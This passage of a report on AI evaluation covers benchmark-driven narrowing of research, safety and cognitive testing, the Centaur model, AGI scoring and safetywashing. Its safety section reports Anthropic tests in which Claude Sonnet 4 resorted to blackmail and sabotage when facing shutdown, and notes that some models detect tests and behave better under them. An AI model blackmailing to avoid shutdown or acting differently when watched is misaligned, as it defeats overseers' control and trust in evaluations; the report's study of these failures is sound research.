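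This change also involved values, because a test that ignores the cost of data and computing favours rich companies and gives researchers no credit for protecting privacy or saving energy. Dotan and Milli conclude that ImageNet did not straightforwardly show deep learning to be better than its rivals. They are right about machine learning in general, since a hospital with 200 cases of a rare disease needs a method that can learn from that few. But ImageNet was a fair test for a company with millions of photographs to sort. Since neural networks had already won other contests, the conditions at ImageNet cannot fully explain their success.

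### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts more weight on computers. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the ideas behind deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time were badly suited to them. An ordinary processor works largely step by step and spends much of its time moving data to and from memory. A neural network needs enormous numbers of simple multiplications, many of which the right chip can do at the same time.

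Graphics processors, made for video games, turned out to be well suited to neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers mostly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which were convenient for writing logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

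Hooker warns that chips designed for today's networks may hold back new ideas. Capsule networks, for instance, were meant to improve how computers recognise rotated objects and the way parts fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that most researchers use.

Hardware explains when deep learning took over better than benchmarks do. Benchmarks spread from 1987, but deep learning took over only after researchers had learned to train networks on graphics processors. No AI benchmark had led anyone to build those processors, so hardware was initially a separate cause. The two causes are no longer separate. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that the dominant approach in a field influences which new tools people develop. According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to produce,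 so manufacturers design chips for methods that already have many users, and benchmark results help determine which methods those are.

### Ideas that need time to prove useful

Narrowing could do harm if the field has not yet found the best method for everything it will need, and Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that nobody can know in advance whether it has. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose becoming important for another. For example, bones that were part of the jaw in the ancestors of mammals now carry sound in the middle ear. An idea can also become useful for a new purpose, but only if people keep working on it while it looks uncompetitive.

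Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by making this survival harder. A new method has to compete with an established one that has years of tuning and ready-made software behind it. Benchmarks also affect who takes part. NeurIPS began as a meeting place for neuroscientists, cognitive scientists, physicists and computer scientists, but most of these groups have since moved to its margins. Their absence matters because useful ideas often come from unusual combinations. The attention mechanism, which lets a network relate each word in a text to the others, came partly from research on translation and later became part of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

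The argument that benchmarks have narrowed AI research is plausible, but several of the historical examples support it less well than they seem to. Lotfi and colleagues say that researchers set neural networks aside in the late 1990s because support vector machines appeared stronger on the benchmarks of the era. Yet on MNIST, the best-known benchmark of the time, neural networks were slightly ahead in 1999. Koch and Peterson give other reasons for the shift: neural networks were slow to train, often needed several attempts and came with no guarantee of finding a good solution, while support vector machines had an attractive mathematical theory. An earlier setback, in 1969, followed a book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not solve certain problems. Theory contributed much to both setbacks, and a benchmark did much to restore neural networks' reputation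 in 2012.

Another example is machine translation, where neural approaches existed by 1997 but statistical methods dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of the neural approach, but argue that benchmarks also delayed it. However, the networks of 1997 may simply have needed faster computers and more data, in which case more patient reviewers could not have made them succeed much sooner.

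Generative adversarial networks, however, show that a new idea could be published without a record score. These systems learn to produce realistic images by training one network to fool another. When Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues introduced them in 2014, they did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

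A better example is the long short-term memory network, a 1997 design that helps a network retain information from earlier parts of a sequence. It gathered citations slowly for about a decade and later powered voice assistants. Even this design was only delayed, and the delay may have had causes other than benchmarks.

All of these examples are ideas that eventually succeeded, because nobody can list the ones that disappeared. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare it to conservation, where people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will prove essential. Extinction is permanent, whereas researchers can return to an old paper, but a paper preserves only part of what a research group knows. Training early neural networks took a great deal of practical skill, and a field could lose such skill if everyone who had it moved on.

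The argument is more convincing about safety. Developers of earlier benchmarks could often rely on ready-made right answers, such as whether a photograph contains a bird or who has won a game of Go under its existing rules. Lotfi and colleagues say that no such answer exists for whether a system is safe, interpretable or aligned with human values, because people first have to agree on what these words require. Common definitions of fairness, for example, can be impossible to satisfy together. If researchers compete on an early safety metric, they may make it the standard before anyone has checked that it measures what matters.

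The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because ImageNet's labels also involved judgement and some safety questions have clear answers, such as whether an agent deleted a file after its user told it not to. But researchers have had decades to learn which tests of ability predict success elsewhere, and they have no comparable record for safety. A safety metric can mislead, as when Anthropic's training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of broader audits.

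### Does deep learning dominate because it works better?

Deep learning may have taken over simply because it works better. It outperformed other methods in vision, speech and language, and later in predicting the shapes of proteins. Researchers who abandon a weaker method are doing what good evaluation should encourage. Koch and Peterson themselves say that the monoculture has brought AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence. They think it is impossible to say whether such a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than freely chosen basic research.

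Benchmarks have also helped overturn established methods, including rule-based speech recognition in the 1980s and those that led computer vision before AlexNet. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts that benchmarks give large technology companies a structural advantage but still credits benchmarks with driving progress.

It is hard to show that deep learning is better than every alternative, because the alternatives have had much less investment. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) point out in *Should attention be all we need?* that someone challenging neural networks with a Bayesian method would lack the software, accumulated experience and colleagues. In their view, the only way to find out whether other approaches would work better is to put similar time and effort into them.

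They describe a small comparison of this kind within deep learning. Transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, had overtaken older convolutional networks on image benchmarks. Convolutional networks became competitive again on large image datasets after researchers gave them some of the engineering improvements that had helped transformers. Part of the transformers' lead had evidently come from those improvements rather than the basic design. This is good evidence that a leaderboard can exaggerate the difference between two methods, but we can learn little from it about deep learning as a whole, because both methods belong to it.

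Nobody has observed modern AI research without benchmarks. The closest substitute would be a comparison of subfields that had similar data and hardware but differed in how much they relied on benchmarks. Together with trials of neglected methods, it could separate the main explanations, which predict different results:

| Main cause of the narrowing | Subfields with similar data and hardware but few benchmarks | A neglected method given equal time and money |
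|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Researchers use a wider range of methods | It often catches up |
| Hardware | The range is just as narrow | It catches up only on chips that suit it |
| Deep learning works better | The range is just as narrow | It stays behind even on suitable chips |

Comparing subfields would need care, because researchers adopt benchmarks most readily where answers are easy to score, and deep learning may work best on the same tasks. It would help to measure the range of methods before and after each subfield adopted benchmarks. Speech recognition is a useful case because it adopted them long before graphics processors mattered. Carnegie Mellon switched to its rival's statistical method soon after the first DARPA contest. The switch is consistent with benchmarks narrowing research, but also with the statistical method simply being better.

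Only trials with equal investment could settle that question, and they would be expensive. Koch and Peterson cite an estimate that training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 once costs $1 million to $2 million, and a team developing a new method would need many attempts. A government could still afford to fund a few neglected methods for ten years without setting benchmark targets, choosing at random among equally promising proposals. It could then compare the results with deep learning on tasks that neither side had chosen.

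## How do performance, safety and cognitive evaluations differ?

Anyone who ran such a trial would first have to decide what counts as doing better, because one system might complete the most tasks, another might do the least harm when it goes wrong, and a third might solve problems in the most human-like way. Researchers usually test for these qualities separately. Performance evaluation measures how well a system completes tasks, safety evaluation looks for harm the system can or will cause, and cognitive evaluation tries to identify which abilities or processes explain its behaviour.

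Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, describe all three approaches in a survey that divides the field into six. The table below mostly follows their account:

| | Performance | Safety | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which system completes the tasks best? | Can the system do harm, and will it? | What abilities or processes lie behind the behaviour? |
| Good result | A higher score than rival systems | No serious failure after a determined search | A pattern of answers that fits one explanation better than others |
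| Test items | A fixed set, often with one right answer each | Situations that testers design to provoke bad behaviour | Tasks that vary one feature at a time, often adapted from psychology |
| Summary | An average | The worst cases, sometimes with a failure rate | An estimate of an ability, or a comparison with people |
| Who does it | Mainly AI researchers | Developers and researchers, including specialists in security and biology | Mainly researchers in psychology, cognitive science and AI |
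| What a failure means | Lost marks | A danger to fix, or a reason not to release the system | A clue to how the system works |

These categories overlap. Safety evaluators often report averages too, and a cognitive test becomes a benchmark once people rank systems by it.

### Performance: an average over chosen tasks

Humanity's Last Exam is a typical performance evaluation, with fixed questions and a ranking by accuracy. The leading model in September 2026 scored 54.80%, answering about 1,370 of the 2,500 public questions correctly. Each mistake lowered its score by 0.04 percentage points, whether the question was about a hummingbird's tendons or a patient's symptoms. Mistranslating a Roman tombstone would not be a reason to withdraw a model.

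This is a sensible way to compare systems because, if they all face the same questions under the same conditions, any difference in scores comes from the systems or from chance. Its weak point is the assumption that the test items represent what people will use the systems for.

The model that scores highest on a test of mostly short factual questions may be the wrong choice for an office that asks mostly long ones. If the test reported scores for each type of question separately, the office could change the weights, as with English and Swahili. But reweighting cannot help with kinds of work that the test leaves out, such as the open-ended questions that the exam's organisers barred.

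Sampling tasks from real work is a better solution, but the sample goes out of date because people give more capable systems harder jobs. A test based on last year's requests may therefore overstate how well a system handles this year's.

### Safety: the search for the worst case

Much safety evaluation is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to get a model to do something it shouldn't. The testers use the model's response to adjust their next attempt. There is often no answer key, so somebody has to judge whether a response was harmful.

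In 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested models for blackmail and sabotage in situations that testers had designed in advance. Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour rate was 22%, which shows that the model was capable of such behaviour and that it was more than a rare occurrence in those situations. The rate doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because few users will ever threaten to shut it down while giving it the means to blackmail them. Once the tests had revealed the behaviour, the team could try to train it away. Burden and colleagues count it as an advantage of safety evaluation that it finds failures concrete enough for developers to fix.

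The lowest misbehaviour rate Anthropic achieved by training on similar dilemmas was about 1%. A score of 99% would be close to perfect on a performance test, but a model with a 1% failure rate would have a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once across 100 of these dilemmas, if the cases were independent.

In general, if a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of at least one failure in n independent uses is

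1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 10,000 uses, this gives:

| Share of uses in which the system behaves well | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The averages in the first column differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would count as a tie on most leaderboards. But a failure is almost certain with the first system and unlikely with the last.

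Performance and safety evaluations can rank systems differently. Suppose system A completes 95% of its tasks and does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000, while system B completes 90% and does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000. Over 10,000 tasks, A completes 500 more than B but causes about 10 harmful incidents, while B causes 0.1 on average. A is the better choice if the incidents are rude emails that someone can apologise for, but not if they are deleted patient records.

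In practice, failures are rarely independent. A system might behave well on every ordinary request but fail every time on one unusual kind that makes up 0.1% of requests. Its average would be 99.9%, and most users would never see a failure, but an attacker who found the weakness could cause one at will. Red teams therefore search for weaknesses instead of sampling requests at random, so a red team that succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts has not shown that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong.

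The hardest assumption to defend in safety evaluation is that a system is safe if testers find no failure. Even with random tests, the evidence builds up slowly. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 failures in 10,000 uses, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, and the result would apply only to situations like those they had tested.

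Burden and colleagues add that small changes in wording can greatly change a language model's responses, and that informal red-teaming may not cover these variations thoroughly. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave better than they would in real use. If they do, more tests of the same kind would only make evaluators more confident in a wrong conclusion.

An unsuccessful search is still some evidence of safety, especially if skilled people had plenty of time and full access to the system. In some fields, engineers go further and set formal limits on how a system can behave. Burden and colleagues find that this approach is used mostly in areas such as autonomous driving, because it requires a detailed understanding of the system, which nobody has for large language models.

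### Cognitive evaluation: what mistakes reveal

A pupil and a calculator can both get every sum right, so correct answers are poor evidence that two systems work in the same way. Mistakes can be more informative. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measured whether people and image-recognition networks misclassify the same pictures, which they call error consistency.

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures by chance alone. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, their expected agreement is

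expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 90 of 100 pictures right. Their κ still depends on how many mistakes they share. The agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. If they share none of their ten mistakes, they agree on 80 pictures and κ is about −0.11. If they share one, they agree on 82 and κ is 0. If they share eight, they agree on 96 and κ is about 0.78.

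In one experiment, ten people and several networks classified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and people then chose from 16 categories. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was no higher, at 0.066, between a person and CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the brain and called the best current model of part of the primate visual system. The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other, so they made much the same mistakes despite their different designs.

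Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors more like people's on silhouettes but less like people's on ordinary photographs, so more accurate networks were not reliably more human-like. Only two people took part in the photograph comparison. The networks date from 2019 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current systems.

A high κ would not prove that a network sees as people do. κ doesn't take into account which wrong answer each observer gave, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a lorry count as agreeing. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that two sorting programs can follow different procedures and always produce the same list. Shared errors are therefore necessary for a shared strategy, but not sufficient. They can also be undesirable, for example when a hospital uses software to check its doctors' X-ray readings and wants each to catch the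 other's mistakes.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce human behaviour on a much larger scale. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. In one kind of experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines whose odds they don't know. The collection, called Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

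The team then created Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each participant's next choice. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained only a small added set, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single processor.

To measure how well a model predicts choices, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did. Lower scores are better. A probability of 80% gives a score of 0.22, and 50% gives 0.69. On participants whose data the team had kept out of training, Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58 (about 56%), and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments averaged 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

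Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets. Another added a third slot machine, and on that one Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the specialised model 0.98 (lower is better). Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although the team had deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

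These results show that one model can predict choices in many kinds of experiment, but its lead over the specialised models is partly due to the test. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit specialised models to each participant separately, whereas in this test the models had to predict the choices of people they had never been fitted to.

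*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), from the same research programme, found that training a model to be useful can make it less human-like. The researchers assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions or reason step by step. The base models predicted human responses better in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training, but were larger in newer generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

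The gap was among the largest on reasoning tasks. People often reason badly on these tasks, so a model that learns to give the right answer becomes worse at predicting what people will answer. A company selling a tutor would want the right answer, while a psychologist simulating pupils would want the model to reproduce their mistakes.

### Does Centaur use the task or the pattern of choices?

Centaur could have achieved its scores without using most of the information participants had. People often repeat their previous choice or alternate between two options, so a model could predict many choices from those habits alone. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had performed best. They removed the instructions, then replaced them with a false instruction to always answer "J", and finally removed everything except the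 choices.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the false order. It beat them on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But its predictions were significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of what they had removed. The false order is also an odd test, because Centaur had learned to predict what participants do in ordinary experiments, where none of them received such an order.

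A broader test supports a different conclusion. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text from 27 experiments. They calculated how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

R = (chance score − score with text removed) / (chance score − original score)

Guessing between two options gives a score of 0.69. If a model's score worsened from 0.44 to 0.48, R would be about 0.84. R also averaged about 0.84 when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the choices and minimal instructions, R was −0.26.

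The models therefore depended heavily on the content of the experiments, and on average they could not perform well using habits of choice alone. However, the vague phrases were unlike anything in their training, which may have exaggerated the loss. These eight models also had at most 14 billion parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion. Still, Oh and Gobet covered far more experiments than Liu and Ding, and their results make it unlikely that models of this kind succeed through such shortcuts alone.

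### Can it behave like a person unaided?

Predicting the next choice is easier than producing a whole series of choices. Suppose someone picks the left-hand slot machine 60 times and then, when it stops paying out, picks the right-hand one 40 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it has to generate the choices itself, it will never switch machines.

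Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play by itself, with only its own choices and their results as history. In a game where the better slot machine changed halfway through, Centaur adapted weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama adapted better, despite being worse at prediction. The human-like behaviour used for comparison came from a standard mathematical model of learning rather than from people, so the result is less direct. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, such as still following a rule that no longer applied.

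The two teams disagree about another slot-machine task, which measures whether people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play this game by itself and found that it earned about as much as people and explored in similar ways. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not respond to the number of turns as people do. Both could be right, since a player can earn as much as people without varying its choices as they do. The response to the number of turns is more informative about cognition, because psychologists designed the task to detect it.

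In other tests, Centaur exceeded human limits. According to O'Grady's story in *Science*, which also appeared as Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. The team's paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that Centaur had never faced severe tests and lacks the most basic limits on human thought.

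These failures show that Centaur cannot reliably stand in for people in new experiments. Its predictions may still be accurate for experiments like those it was trained on, and researchers could use it there to plan a study before recruiting participants.

### Prediction and explanation

Even perfect predictions of people's choices would not explain how people make them. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They compare it with Soar and ACT-R, two long-running attempts to describe the mind as a set of interacting mechanisms, such as memory and the selection of goals. Such theories all rule out certain patterns of behaviour, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict that pattern as easily as the real one if trained on suitable data. Its success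 therefore does little to explain why human memory has the limits it does.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related objection, that Centaur's supporters assume functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is the view that a process counts as mental because of the job it does, not what it is made of. But most functionalists care about how a system's parts work together as well as about its final output, so they too would want to know how Centaur arrives at its predictions.

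Binz and colleagues found that after Centaur was trained on Psych-101, its internal activity became better at predicting brain scans of people doing one of the tasks, even though the training included no brain data. Orr and colleagues reply that nobody has shown which parts of Centaur correspond to which parts of the brain. The brain data give researchers a reason to look further inside the model, but they do not yet explain human choice.

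Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects the comparison with people more generally, arguing that a language model's known mechanism, predicting the next piece of text, is enough to explain its behaviour without crediting it with understanding. This goes too far, because we can know what a system has learned to predict without knowing what calculations it uses, and some ways of predicting human choices could resemble human thought more than others.

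Centaur can help psychologists without being a theory itself. People are partly inconsistent, so no model can predict their choices perfectly. Oh and Gobet propose using systems like Centaur to estimate how much of this behaviour is predictable. If Centaur predicts certain choices well and an existing theory does not, the theory is missing something, and researchers can examine those choices to find it. NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* also describes using Centaur to reveal where classical models fall short. This seems the most defensible role for Centaur, within the kinds of experiment it was trained on.

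### General intelligence as a list of human abilities

Other researchers use human psychology to judge how close AI has come to general intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They check a system against a list of human abilities, whereas François Chollet's definition, behind the ARC-AGI tests, depends on how efficiently a system learns.

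The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together among people. Many modern intelligence tests use the theory. The idea of applying it to machines is older. *AI Evaluation* (2014) noted that the theory's broad abilities resemble the subfields of AI, but questioned whether the field was ready to measure them.

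Hendrycks and colleagues give ten abilities a weight of 10% each. Their results for two OpenAI models were:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
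| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, so it could not learn and retain a user's preferences. Newer models may score differently. The method is also less exposed to contamination than a public exam, because it specifies kinds of task rather than fixed questions, so testers can write new questions.

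Adding up the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and compares models across a range of exponents, p, for combining the scores. The standard formula of this type, for ten scores between 0 and 1, is

overall score = [(a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ + … + a₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

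With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. A lower p penalises uneven scores. At p = 0.5, GPT-5 drops from 57% to 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to 15%. As p approaches 0, both fall to zero, because each scored nothing on at least one ability. The choice of p depends on what the system is for. A company that needs a mathematical assistant can give it a notebook to make up for its poor memory, but a system that must run a project alone for months may fail because of that one weakness.

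Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level ability, not economic value, and that the total score does not directly predict automation. They also want to know whether AI systems have the underlying abilities that people have. The hardest problem for this kind of cognitive evaluation is that a test made for humans may measure something else in a machine.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, accepts that established human tests give evaluators a repeatable procedure. But it argues that this does not establish "measurement invariance", meaning that a score reflects the same quality in people and models. Psychologists can treat the number of digits a person repeats as a measure of working memory because people have to hold the digits in mind. A language model can usually still consult the text in which the digits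 appeared, so Centaur's 256 digits may be closer to copying from a page than to an extraordinary memory. A speed test has a similar problem, since a faster chip can raise a model's score without changing how the model thinks.

This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a machine can match an educated adult on these tasks, because a model that repeats 256 digits has shown that it can do that task, than to someone who uses the score to predict other behaviour, as psychologists do with people. Anyone making such predictions could test many different models on digit recall and on long jobs that require keeping track of changing information. If the models that recalled more digits did no better on the jobs, after allowing for their general ability, digit recall would be a poor measure of working memory in machines.

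## How fragmented is AI evaluation, and what does that cost?

Burden and colleagues describe AI evaluation researchers as working in groups that often develop in isolation, use conflicting terms and overlook each other's contributions. For example, a psychologist testing a language model's memory and a security specialist trying to make the same model misbehave may never read each other's papers. Burden and colleagues' survey is good evidence that evaluators use different methods, but much weaker evidence that they ignore one another.

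### Six evaluation paradigms

The team collected more than 125 papers, mostly from the previous five years, with a few older ones that people still use. It then coded each paper on 11 features, such as whether the study concerned performance or safety, whether it reported an average or a worst case, and which disciplines its authors came from. From these features it identified six evaluation paradigms, groups of studies that share goals, methods and assumptions:

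| Paradigm | What the researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Give systems the same tasks and compare their scores | 72 | 57% |
| Exploratory | Form a hypothesis about how a system behaves and design tasks to test it | 18 | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Estimate a hidden ability, such as arithmetic skill, from a system's answers | 15 | 12% |
| Evals | Look for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour, often by red-teaming | 13 | 10% |
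| Formal testing and verification | Try to guarantee limits on what a system will do | 10 | 7.9% |
| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use a system, often in randomised trials | 4 | 3.2% |

The counts total more than the number of papers because a few papers fit two paradigms. Benchmarking is roughly what this report calls performance evaluation. Evals and formal testing are kinds of safety evaluation, and exploratory and construct-oriented studies are kinds of cognitive evaluation. Real-world impact studies are a separate category because they measure people working with a system rather than the system alone.

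The percentages describe the team's collection, not how common each paradigm is in the field. The team deliberately looked for papers that differed from one another, which makes rare kinds of study seem more common than they are. If the field had published 10,000 papers, with 9,500 on benchmarking and 50 on real-world impact, the team could still have collected 72 benchmarking papers and 4 impact papers by picking under 1% of the former and 8% of the latter. Burden and colleagues note that the recent focus on language models may instead have given benchmarking too large a share. Estimating the true shares would require listing every evaluation paper from a set of journals and conferences and coding a random sample.

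Burden and colleagues also assume that the paradigms are isolated from each other more than they demonstrate it. Papers from the same paradigm cluster together on their map, but they calculated the map from the same features they used to characterise the paradigms. The clusters show that methods differ, but researchers who use different methods can still read each other's work, as surgeons and radiologists do. Evidence of isolation has to come from records of citations and collaborations.

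### Citations and joint papers

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) examines citations between two fields that both build programs to judge text. Researchers on evaluation metrics use these programs to measure the quality of translations and summaries, while researchers on reward models use them to train language models to write answers that score higher. In a sample of up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other.

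A citation rate under 10% is low for researchers with such similar problems, but the method was rough. Gehrmann assigned cited papers to a field by words in their titles and abstracts, such as "metric", "reward" and "policy", which will have missed some relevant papers and included irrelevant ones. The metrics papers also cited their own field only 15% to 20% of the time, since a paper on judging summaries mostly cites other work on summaries. The rate for the other field looks less extreme by comparison.

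Larger studies cover AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers tend to worry about losing control of powerful systems, and ethics researchers about unfairness and other present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 6,442 on safety or ethics. The study then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. It found that 83.1% of the links joined people from the same field, well above the roughly 50% expected if people had chosen their co-authors regardless of field.

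Roytburg and Miller go too far, however, in saying that over four-fifths of collaborations were between people who worked exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. By their own count, 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had worked on both. The percentages they report for each field are consistent with a calculation that uses only two groups, so they seem either to have assigned these authors to one field or the other or to have left them out.

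Other measures show a smaller gap. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. This was true of 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of mixed pairs (one researcher from each field) and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly more likely to be linked to a safety researcher than to each other. If the field labels had been shuffled randomly, 21.5% of mixed pairs would have been linked.

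Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% after they shuffled the labels, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the whole network.

Researchers can read each other's work without writing papers together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers from the two fields. A language model scored how far each paper discussed the other field's positions and combined the two fields' ideas. It classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement" and only 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the fields.

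Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores cannot show that a refusal was deliberate. Someone writing about errors in face recognition may have no reason to discuss whether advanced AI could escape human control. A better test would check whether papers on problems that both fields study cite the other field's work. The two fields share some concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

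These studies give good evidence that safety and ethics researchers form separate communities. They don't show the same for the six evaluation paradigms, which none of them compared.

### Safetywashing

Researchers in separate communities can still measure much the same thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks do not. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

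They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then combined the results into a single number for each model:

capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j. The weights w spread the models out as widely as possible, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call the resulting score the first principal component. With only two benchmarks, and models that tended to do well or badly on both, each weight would be 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. In the real data, the first principal component captured 71% of the variation among the chat models.

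Finally, the team compared the order of the models on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order and 0 means no relation. In these results a higher safety score always means a safer model:

| Safety benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
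| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text designed to defeat refusals | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

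For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual figures are out of date.

A high correlation means that the safety benchmark ranks the tested models in much the same order as a ranking by capability. A company could therefore improve its safety score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Even GPQA, a science test built for research on supervising AI, had a correlation of 0.78 with capability.

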